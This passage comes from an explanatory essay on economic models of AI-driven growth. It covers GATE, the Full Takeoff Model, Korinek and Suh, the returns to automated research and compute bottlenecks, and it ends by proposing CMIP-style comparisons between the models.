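In this example, firms earn a better return on an AI worker that costs less than about $230,000 than on other equipment. But if AI workers cost more than about $63,000 and the saving rate is 25 percent, the machines would wear out faster than saving could replace them once people's contribution had become negligible. Firms could therefore replace many people profitably without starting the kind of growth in the table. Trammell and Korinek add that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable even if they never get cheaper.

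In GATE, chip performance per dollar initially doubles every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. Together these trends would more than halve the chip cost of a given AI worker each year. At that pace, the cost would fall from $29,000 to $5,300 in a little over two years. Robot bodies are unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast, so this applies mainly to office work.

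Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people if σ between capital and labor is above 1. Trammell and Korinek find that it can even be enough for machines to replace people only in making other machines, although consumers then gain less. Suppose capital grows 20 percent a year, while making consumer goods still requires people and their output follows the textbook formula, with a third of income going to capital. Consumption then grows by a third of 20 percent, or about 6.7 percent a year. If σ between capital and labor in making consumer goods is below 1, the supply of labor still limits how much can be produced, however fast the number of machines grows.

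### Korinek and Suh's 18 percent

The same mechanism produces the 18 percent growth rate in Cunningham's collection. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which the share of tasks that machines can do rises along a preset path. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. Machines can do every task after 20 years in the main scenario and after five in a more aggressive one.

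Both scenarios lead to the same long-run growth, because the path of automation determines only when the economy reaches it. The rate itself depends on how productive capital is and how willing people are to wait. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and wear at 10 percent a year. They assume that people value consumption 4 percent less for each year they have to wait. Another parameter, η, measures how much people dislike large differences between their consumption now and later, and they set it at 2. Long-run growth is then

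(0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

The same parameters imply that people save 56 percent of output. By Epoch AI's figures, the world now saves about 27 percent, and at that rate Korinek and Suh's economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year. Most of the 18 percent growth therefore comes from the assumption that people would double their saving rate. People in the model have a strong reason to save more, because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. But nobody has observed how much a whole society saves when returns are that high.

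Before full automation, the economy can also run short of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital does as much work as a person in any task that machines can do. Automation outruns capital once each automated task has no more capital than each remaining human task has workers. This happens when

share of tasks automated = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Their simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. If capital per worker stayed at that level, the shortage of machines would begin once they could do 82 percent of tasks, whatever the value of σ. Beyond that point, making machines able to do another task would add nothing to output until there were more machines. Some people would go back to tasks that machines can also do, and wages would fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

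Over longer periods, the outcome depends on whether automation or capital grows faster. Suppose firms automate x percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.5, as in the simulations, the output ceiling rises at x/(1−σ) percent a year, and growth matches that rate as long as x is below 9. Above 9, growth stays at 18 percent because capital cannot grow any faster. Above 18, automation permanently outpaces capital and wages stop growing. In American private business, the automation rate since 1950 has been 1.7 percent a year, well within the range where automation limits growth. GATE's curve gives a rate of 10.9 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, which would make capital the limit.

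These simulations assume that firms can move capital freely between tasks, but some capital can't be repurposed. For example, a truck can't run a language model. Korinek and Suh also analyze a sudden advance that requires a new kind of capital, such as AI chips. At first, people keep doing the newly automatable tasks because the chips don't exist yet. Chips earn very high returns, so all investment goes into them until they become plentiful and their returns fall to those of other capital. This could take a long time if chip factories are hard to build.

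### Land and other inputs in fixed supply

More saving cannot produce more land, and many people expect natural resources to stop rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek examine this case by giving land a fixed share of income. The rest goes to capital and labor, and once machines can replace people, nearly all of it goes to capital. Long-run growth is then

growth = TFP growth / (1 − capital's share)

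This is the textbook multiplier of 1.5 for turning TFP gains into GDP gains, but with a larger capital share. With a land share of 5 percent and full automation, capital's share rises to 95 percent and the multiplier becomes 20. TFP growth of 1 percent a year, which now supports output growth of 1.5 percent when the workforce is constant, would eventually support 20 percent. Growth would then stay at that rate rather than keep accelerating.

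The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. Suppose automation becomes complete when a unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, people save 25 percent of their income, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, output growth starts at about 4 percent and takes some 80 years to reach 10 percent. If AI workers were cheap enough for a unit of capital to produce a full unit of output a year at the start, output would grow 20 percent a year from the beginning. The cost of AI workers would therefore matter more than the share of land over the next few decades.

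If land's share of income were 10 percent instead of 5, the multiplier would be halved, and so would long-run growth. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share has not noticeably increased, and they note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth. But a fixed share assumes that σ between resources and everything else is 1. If σ is lower, resources receive a rising share of income as machines multiply, and they eventually limit output. Studies of energy often find that σ is well below 1 over short periods and higher over longer ones, so resources could hold back a sudden expansion more than a gradual one.

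Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that growth eventually stops. They assume that the fixed input receives 10 percent of income and that technology stays constant, so capital stops accumulating once the return on further investment is too low to justify delaying consumption. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's finding of steady growth, which requires technology to keep improving.

By default, GATE leaves out land and natural resources but limits computation by the heat it gives off. Epoch AI assumes that computers could use at most 1 percent of the energy the earth radiates in a year, or about a hundred times the world's present energy use. With the most efficient chips of the current type, this would allow 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Even with the algorithms of 2025, that could run 200 trillion AI workers on the hardest tasks, or more than 50,000 for every human worker. The limit therefore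 has little effect on near-term growth, unlike the difficulty of building power plants and chip factories.

### How the models set investment

In Acemoglu's estimate, more investment cannot replace the workforce. It adds modestly to the GDP gain, and no further growth follows. That assumption is reasonable if AI handles 4.6 percent of tasks, since new machines would still need people for nearly everything else, but it would be a poor one if AI could do most work.

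In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets the rules that connect investment to growth by hand. Output in each period helps pay for the next period's capital and computing power, while the human workforce and ordinary TFP follow preset paths. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls the moment when people recognize AI's economic potential a "wake-up", after which they start to increase their investment. Apart from this change, the amount they invest doesn't depend on how much profit they expect. Such rules can follow recent trends, but actual investment could grow faster than they predict if the returns to AI became enormous, or more slowly if investors lost confidence.

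GATE replaces such rules with the planner's preferences. Epoch AI uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for computing power and research operate. The model discounts future consumption at 5 percent a year and sets η at 1.45. With a lower η, people more readily give up consumption now to have more later. If η were 1.45 instead of 2 in Korinek and Suh's model, the economy would save 70 percent of output and grow by 25 percent a year.

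The planner cannot buy unlimited chips at today's price, because costs rise when production expands quickly. In GATE's formula, if the planner adds as many chips in one year as already exist, each new chip costs ten times as much as it would without this effect. If the planner adds twice that many, each costs 39 times as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose loosely how steeply costs rise, making the increase much steeper than is usually assumed for other capital. It has better evidence on how long new production takes, from a study of 635 chip factories, which typically took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production. The planner can also pay for research into better chip designs, which improve only new chips, and better algorithms, which let every existing chip run more AI workers.

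Despite these costs, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho attribute this to the size of the potential gain. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If an annual gain of $50 trillion began in ten years instead of eleven, the extra year would be worth about $30 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate. A $25 trillion investment could therefore pay off if it brought full automation forward by one year, even without counting the extra growth.

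The calculation assumes that the planner will receive the whole gain and knows that full automation is possible. A private investor has neither advantage, and competition between AI developers could pass most of the gain on to their customers. In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure, 20 percent of world output or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest several reasons why investors might hold back, including future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and a tendency to expect things to stay as they are. They also acknowledge that investors may see obstacles the model omits.

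### GATE with three brakes

GATE's three optional brakes represent some of these obstacles. The first accounts for developers being unable to charge for all the benefits of their research, since competitors learn from it too. In Potlogea and Ho's run, each dollar of research spending counts as only ten cents. Epoch AI notes that this also reduces what society gains from the research, so the brake overstates the problem.

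The second brake is investors' uncertainty about how many tasks AI will be able to do. Potlogea and Ho assume that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can do all of them. The possibility that progress will stop at 30 percent gives investors much less reason to spend trillions now. The third brake divides people equally among all tasks and prevents them from switching, which lowers the maximum possible output.

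The resulting growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, which Potlogea and Ho compare with the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Even with all three brakes, growth becomes explosive around full automation.

The first two brakes reduce initial investment in AI from 24 to about 15 percent of GWP, and nearly all the reduction comes from uncertainty. Limiting the benefits of research barely changes investment in the first year, probably because chips account for most early spending. Even 15 percent of GWP is about $16 trillion, about eighty times what the major AI firms spent in 2024. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI says that more than a fifth of yearly output could go back into AI even under uncertainty.

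The uncertainty in GATE is much milder than what real investors face. Its planner is unsure only about how far automation can go, and that doubt ends as soon as AI has automated more than 30 percent of tasks. By the time growth reaches 12 percent, when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, the planner is again certain of full automation. AI still automates every task in the simulation, so the run shows how growth changes when investors have doubts that turn out to be wrong. It leaves out the case in which automation stops at 30 percent.

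### Critics of GATE and Epoch AI's replies

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin gave GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 a chance of about one in a thousand. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), they argue that housing, medical trials and much physical work could not expand that quickly. Benzell argues that even if AI able to do all remote work arrived immediately, and such work made up a quarter of employment, firms would have to automate practically all of it by 2027 to approach the forecast. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the forecast either, so the dispute is mostly about what else the model can show.

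Benzell and Fradkin also found it hard to get slow growth out of GATE. Even the most pessimistic settings they tried gave world growth of 10 percent in 2030. This weakens Potlogea and Ho's argument that fast growth is a robust result, since the interface may not let users choose assumptions that would prevent it. In discussing this kind of objection, Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more and more bottlenecks would guarantee the slow growth skeptics expect. But leaving out a known bottleneck also affects the result. For example, including the delay in building robots is easier to justify than assuming that software can do physical work such as bricklaying without them.

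Benzell mainly objects to using a planner to set the saving rate. He would let users choose the rate directly, because the planner's preferences are a confusing way to determine it and strongly affect the results. Full automation would move about two thirds of income from workers to owners of capital, so saving would depend on who those owners are and what they do with the money. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that people who live mainly on capital income today save more than people who live on wages, which suggests that saving would rise. But they also cite models in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it. Governments add to the uncertainty because they could run large deficits to support displaced workers or finance a national AI program.

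Growth in the AK formula depends heavily on the saving rate. If A is one half and wear is 5 percent, saving 15 percent of income gives growth of 2.5 percent a year, and saving 50 percent gives 20 percent. Preferences like the planner's do imply high saving when capital earns a lot. Epoch AI cites a review of studies whose average result for the United States implies an η of about 1.7, but Korinek and Suh's economy would need an η of 10 before people saved as little as they do now. However, the studies measure responses to ordinary changes in interest rates, and returns of 40 percent a year are far outside that range. Benzell's suggestion would be a sensible addition to GATE because it would separate the model's assumptions about technology from its assumptions about saving.

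Benzell also objects that the planner trains each AI system once, while competing companies waste computation by repeating much of one another's work. He suggests dividing training computation by the number of leading developers, about five, but says this might delay progress by only about a year because computation grows so quickly.

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review GATE before releasing it. In his published review, Golub recommends the paper for an economics journal but questions the idea of accumulating AI workers. An AI worker is a running program that a company can switch on or off, so chips, software and ideas accumulate rather than workers. The distinction doesn't change GATE's equations, which already calculate the number of AI workers from the available computation.

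Golub's more serious objection is that GATE keeps σ between tasks fixed while AI's abilities change completely. An AI system that first helps experienced workers might later manage or replace them, so people and AI could become better or worse substitutes as AI improves. He suspects that some of the model's main results depend on this assumption. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent very fast growth. This answers only part of the objection, because they tested a lower σ that was still constant, not one that changes as AI improves.

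He also doubts that private companies necessarily invest too little. Developers ignore some of the benefits they create for others, but also some of the risks, including loss of control over weapons and political instability. Companies racing for a dominant position might even invest too much. GATE's research brake accounts only for the benefits developers don't capture. Potlogea and Ho accept that their case for more investment must be weighed against AI's harms, but they don't quantify those harms.

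Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks GATE's results are too cautious. In another review published by Epoch AI, he says GATE represents how income from AI pays for new chip factories better than earlier models did. But GATE leaves out AI that is faster or more capable than people, an assumption he calls "fatal." Such AI might build chip factories much more quickly or find another way to make chips, which would make GATE's steep expansion costs too high. It might also speed up the research that makes AI workers cheaper. When Greenblatt ran the model, its most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than the outcome he considers most likely.

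Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE cannot reproduce the rapid software improvement that some AI researchers expect unless the whole economy also grows by more than 1,000 percent a year. They respond to critics more generally by noting that some find the model too aggressive and others too conservative, so people should be less certain that explosive growth is either impossible or inevitable. That advice is reasonable, but criticism from both sides doesn't mean the forecasts are about right, because the two groups object to different parts of the model. GATE could underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how quickly firms adopt it, and the two errors may not be the same size.

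## Whether automated research speeds up growth

Machines that build more machines can raise output quickly even if technology does not improve. If AI also takes over research, the machines improve too, and each improvement can help produce the next. Older technologies also had such feedback loops. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. As AI replaces people in more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the research.

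### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. λ is the return to more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same researchers make progress at an eighth of their old rate once technology has doubled.

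Models with a positive β are called semi-endogenous. In these models, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth, so lasting growth needs ever more research effort. The long-run growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. A permanent tenfold increase in effort eventually multiplies technology by 10^(λ/β). Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate λ/β at about 1/3 for the whole economy, which implies a factor of about 2.15.

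Their data cannot show whether λ and β are both high or both low, and the difference affects how quickly AI advances technology. Suppose technology is growing 1 percent a year when AI multiplies research effort by ten, and effort then stays at the new level. If λ is 1 and β is 3, growth jumps to 10 percent a year, then halves in a little over three years. If λ is 1/3 and β is 1, growth rises only to 2.2 percent a year and takes 46 years to halve. In both cases, technology ends up about 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been without AI.

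### Conditions for explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek first consider an economy in which machines can replace researchers but production still needs people. Output then grows in proportion to A · L, where L is the workforce, and so does the stock of machines. If machines do the research, research effort is also proportional to A · L, and the equation becomes

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ−β) · L^λ

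Better technology now makes further ideas harder to find, but it also raises output, which funds more machines to look for them. If λ/β is above 1, the second effect is stronger and growth accelerates without limit, even with a constant population. If λ/β is below 1, long-run growth in technology is still proportional to population growth, but the multiplier rises from λ/β to λ/(β−λ). At the economy-wide estimate of 1/3 for λ/β, with population growing 1 percent a year, long-run growth in technology rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

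Growth could be much faster for a while, because the world could add AI researchers quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. A temporary burst of research could also have a permanent effect if it led to machines that can do production work.

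The condition is easier to meet when machines do more of the production. With a constant population, suppose output is A · K^α, where K is capital. A 1 percent improvement in technology then eventually raises output and capital by 1/(1−α) percent, the same multiplier that turns a TFP gain into a larger GDP gain. Research effort rises with capital, so growth explodes if

λ/β > 1 − α

With α at one third, λ/β must exceed two thirds. (The threshold was 1 in the previous case because A measured output per worker there, which already includes the extra capital.) If machines can do all production work and 5 percent of income goes to land, α is 0.95 and λ/β only has to exceed 0.05. Without any fixed input, any positive return to research is enough.

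The estimate of 1/3 therefore rules out lasting explosive growth from automated research alone, but allows it if machines also do production. Even then, reaching high growth rates could take decades if AI workers are expensive.

### Estimates of returns to research

Estimates of λ/β for AI's own inputs are much higher than 1/3. The efficiency of computer chips has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of chip researchers has grown a fifth as fast. If their work explains all the progress, λ/β is about 5. For software, Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed several fields and estimated that the computation needed for many AI abilities has halved about once a year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which implies a ratio above 1.

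*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this result with other estimates for software. Those estimates cover image recognition (Davidson and Houlden, 2025; Ho and Whitfill, 2025), language models (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and chess programs (Erdil et al., 2024). The table adds the economy-wide figures, including one from Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who correct for the decline in researchers' average ability as the profession has grown.

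| Field | λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | | Bloom and colleagues |
| Whole economy, constant researcher ability | 0.6 | | Ekerdt and Wu |
| Computer chips | 5 | | Bloom and colleagues |
| Software, several fields | | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
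| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the software ranges include 1, so the evidence does not settle whether better software could keep speeding up its own development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, but considers it plausible that returns are high enough for hyperbolic growth.

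A high figure for chips or software may not apply elsewhere, partly because these estimates attribute all progress to a field's own researchers. Chipmakers also benefited from advances in other industries, and AI developers had far more computing power for experiments each year. If those inputs grow more slowly in future, extra researchers will achieve less than the estimates imply.

The estimates also measure different things. Halving the computation behind a chatbot's answer is a large gain for AI developers but a small one for an economy in which software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. A high return in software means that AI can quickly become cheaper to run, but how much this raises output depends on which tasks AI can do and which bottlenecks remain.

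AI researchers might, however, get better returns than human ones. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a large AI system could coordinate its work better than separate people can, which would raise λ. It might also search combinations of ideas too large for a human mind, which would lower β. And developers can copy their best system, whereas a human profession has to draw on less able people as it grows. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for this decline in ability raises the economy-wide ratio to 0.6, which is still too low for automated research to cause an explosion by itself.

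### Research in the growth models

Acemoglu leaves research out of his estimate. Trammell and Korinek note that many other economists also concentrate on production, partly because they understand it better than research and partly because earlier automation mostly affected less skilled work. AI may not follow that pattern, since scientists and researchers are the most exposed of 11 groups of occupations in the exposure ratings Acemoglu uses.

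Davidson's model automates research, but only research on AI. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Each combines people, capital and effective compute, and AI takes over a growing share of the tasks. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute, and more effective compute allows more research. General TFP follows a preset path, so AI in the model cannot speed up the discovery of drugs, materials or farming methods.

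In GATE, chips and algorithms each improve according to a version of the research equation, but R stands for dollars spent on research. Epoch AI chose spending so that the model would not have to track human and AI researchers separately. It suggests a lower λ for users who expect people to remain a bottleneck. Because research depends on spending, better algorithms speed up later research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. GATE therefore cannot produce an explosion in software while the rest of the economy grows normally.

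Epoch AI also sets ceilings on the efficiency of chips and algorithms. As efficiency approaches its ceiling, the same research effort achieves less, in proportion to the orders of magnitude left. Halfway there, it achieves half as much as it would without a ceiling.

| Model | General TFP | Chips and algorithms | How AI affects research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Rises once as tasks get cheaper | Left out | No effect |
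| Full Takeoff Model | Follows a preset path | Improve through research | AI does a growing share of research on chips and software |
| GATE | Constant | Improve with research spending, up to a ceiling | A richer economy spends more on research |
| Trammell and Korinek | Rises with research | Not modeled separately | Machines replace researchers, by assumption |

The high growth rates in Davidson's model and GATE therefore do not come from faster progress in general science. Including that progress would raise both forecasts by an amount that depends on the uncertain returns to research outside AI.

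### Feedback between fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several research fields in one semi-endogenous growth model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

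Research fields can reinforce each other. Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI does all software research and 5 percent of chip research, and that spending on chips stays constant. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers. If σ between research tasks is 1, each field contributes its λ/β multiplied by the share of its research that AI does, and growth explodes if the contributions add up to more than 1. With λ/β at 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, the total is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.05. Software alone would fall short, but automating 5 percent of chip research is enough to make growth explode. If the true λ/β for chips were 2, the total would be only 0.9, and growth would not explode.

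Davidson and colleagues also simulate the full model, with inputs based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields, the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Growth can therefore explode in the model even if most research outside software is not automated. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation spreads quickly enough. But six years is a weak forecast, because the disputed software estimates also come from recent trends, and the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research.

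### Efficiency and capability

The research equation treats effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead divides AI research into tasks, with σ below 1, and holds the numbers of chips and human researchers constant.

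AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people increasingly limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labor does not grow. A software explosion therefore requires the return to research to exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency.

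Tadepalli measures efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Together they imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at leading developers has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, in logarithms, is 1.07.

The capability estimate uses METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that AI masters research tasks in order of length, and that their lengths follow the same pattern as in METR's tests. Better software alone would then let AI take over about 69 percent of the remaining human research tasks each year. The return is 3.45 with GATE's σ of 0.61 and would still be about 1.9 with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, so stricter bottlenecks between research tasks would not change the conclusion.

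The pace of automation is much less certain. It is about forty times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, so they may not represent how researchers spend their time. If choosing a research direction or running a year-long project takes up more of the work than the tests imply, people will remain a bottleneck for longer.

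Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of them, though he does not treat that figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. One estimate of efficiency progress, based on the falling price of running openly available models, implies a 3.2-fold gain each year, while another, which counts only improvements that work at any scale, implies about 9 percent. The share of simulations that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

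The speedup also depends on how far the return exceeds 1. In Tadepalli's long-run formula, a return of 2 means that each doubling of accumulated research doubles the rate of progress. With a return of 1.07, each doubling speeds up progress by only 5 percent, and accumulated research would have to grow about 20,000-fold to double the rate. By then software might be close to a ceiling like the ones in GATE. An economy could therefore meet the condition for a software explosion without AI progress speeding up much for years.

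### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli counts the computation that runs AI researchers but not the computation they would need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a shortage of computation for experiments would stop such an explosion. In its model, research effort combines researchers with computation for experiments, and the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two.

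If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Software progress then explodes if λ/β exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as technology advances, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

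The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more a company's computation per employee rises in response, the higher σ must be. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which implies that computation and researchers are good substitutes.

But a useful experiment needed far more computation in 2024 than in 2014, because the models under study had grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw computation with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

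Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments each company could run and leaves little information for estimating how companies substitute between experiments and staff. The first estimate does not have this weakness, but it comes from a period when computation was growing faster than staff. A software explosion would reverse that, with vast numbers of AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips.

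Even a moderate need for experiments would make an explosion much harder. If σ is 1 and computation and researchers matter equally, Whitfill and Wu's condition requires λ/β to exceed 2. The estimate of λ/β also falls, because part of past progress came from extra computation. If research computation grew by half an order of magnitude a year, and Tadepalli's figures for efficiency and staff are right, λ/β was about 0.92, less than half the value an explosion would need.

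Growth could still accelerate through the wider economy despite a shortage of computing power, because firms can build more chips and AI can help design better ones. Progress would then depend on chip factories, power plants and the money to pay for them, which expand more slowly than software. GATE's treatment of research fits this case fairly well.

### Data, waiting and laboratory work

Data could limit research in a similar way. Trammell and Korinek point out that recent AI models learned from the stock of text on the internet, and that further advances may need records of what people learn on the job. The supply of these records grows with economic activity, regardless of the number of AI researchers. A return above 1 in software would then not be enough for an explosion, because further progress would require the economy to grow first.

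Some research also has to happen in sequence, because the results of one experiment show which to try next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, but that this could change if AI made research effort grow extremely fast. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times more effort makes research 32 times faster. If λ falls to 0.1 because so many researchers are working at once, the same increase in effort only doubles the speed of research.

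Trammell and Korinek describe a stricter case in which no amount of research effort can raise growth above a maximum rate. Over the past century, the number of researchers rose greatly while growth in the leading economies stayed roughly constant. Ideas may have become harder to find, in which case more automated researchers would help, or growth may already have been near its maximum, in which case they would do little. Better AI might raise the maximum by making research easier to divide, but no one has measured by how much.

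Profits could be another limit. A company that pays for an invention earns most of its return before a competitor improves on the invention. If AI produced improvements every few weeks, companies might not recover the cost of their research and would spend less on it. GATE's default planner does not face this limit.

Physical work, such as growing crops, testing alloys and waiting to see whether patients recover, is probably the most important limit outside software. Suppose such work makes up half of all research, AI does the other half in unlimited quantities, and σ between research tasks is 0.5. Research effort can then at most quadruple if researchers who lose their old tasks can do laboratory work, or double if they cannot. With λ/β at 1/3, technology would eventually be 59 or 26 percent more advanced than without AI. Spread over twenty years, this would add about 2.3 or 1.2 percentage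 points a year to productivity growth. Both figures are far below explosive growth but many times Acemoglu's estimate. Much larger gains would require robots that can do the laboratory work, and even they could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

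## Changing one assumption at a time

Models of AI and growth differ in their assumptions about tasks, savings, σ, investment and research all at once, so a table of their forecasts cannot show how much each difference matters. Climate scientists had a similar problem with their models of the atmosphere, oceans and ice. Since the 1990s they have dealt with it by giving many models the same inputs and comparing the outputs, in an exercise called the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP).

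### How climate scientists compare models

According to CMIP's guidance for its sixth round, every participating climate model runs the same five simulations. The first keeps the atmosphere as it was before industrialization. The second suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide, and the third raises it by 1 percent a year. The fourth simulates only the atmosphere, using observed sea surface temperatures, and the fifth simulates the climate since the nineteenth century. If two models warm by different amounts after the same quadrupling, the difference must come from how they represent clouds, oceans and other parts of the climate, not from different guesses about future emissions.

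Some experiments go further and isolate a single cause. *The Detection and Attribution Model Intercomparison Project (DAMIP v1.0) contribution to CMIP6* (2016) proposes repeating the historical simulation with only one factor changing in each run, whether carbon dioxide, aerosols (fine particles in the air), solar output or volcanic activity. Comparing these runs with the full simulation shows how much of past warming each factor explains in each model.

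The modeling groups also publish their results in a common format, so researchers without a climate model of their own can analyze them. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe the design of the latest round in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. They acknowledge that the modeling groups bear most of the cost while the people who analyze the results get much of the credit. They also warn about relying on agreement between models. Observed trends in sea temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at or beyond the edge of what the sixth-round models simulate, which shows that a whole collection of models can be wrong in the same direction.

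### Parameters and structure

Models can differ in their parameters (the numbers in the equations) or in their structure (the choice of equations). Acemoglu and the OECD's economists use much the same structure with different numbers. GATE differs from both in structure because it includes a process by which investment can multiply AI workers, which Acemoglu's formula lacks.

Economists have tried to separate the two kinds of difference in models that link the economy to the climate. A US government study estimated the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does, using three models with one common parameter, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Its average estimate was $38 a ton, and its 95th percentile was $109. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) later extended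 the approach to six models and three parameters: population growth, TFP growth and the same measure of warming.

Some of the six models are too slow to run thousands of times, so each modeling team ran its model at a limited number of settings, for example with population growth 0.22 percentage points a year above the team's usual assumption. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple equation to each model's results. They separately estimated how likely different values of the three parameters were, drew random values from those distributions, and put them through the fitted equations, which take almost no time to calculate.

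"Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change" compared six models of the economy and climate, and found that the parameters affected the results more than the choice of model did, although the models varied greatly in detail and economic structure. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) usually had much more influence than population or the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

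This finding may not hold for models of AI. All six climate-economy models could take TFP growth as an input, whereas AI models disagree about what determines growth. Researchers also cannot give every AI model the same saving rate or the same σ, because Acemoglu's formula includes neither. A comparison of structures also covers only the models that take part. If none of them includes the delay in building robots, for example, their results will not show how much that delay matters.

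### What an AI comparison would need

No one appears to have published a full comparison of this kind for models of AI and growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the field lacks even a model with validated parameters that links AI's technical abilities to social change. Just estimating how AI's coding ability affects programmers' productivity is difficult, because real software projects involve large, changing codebases and many people. Epoch AI's interactive version of GATE lets users change parameters one at a time, and Davidson ran his simulation with thousands of random inputs, but neither changes the model's structure.

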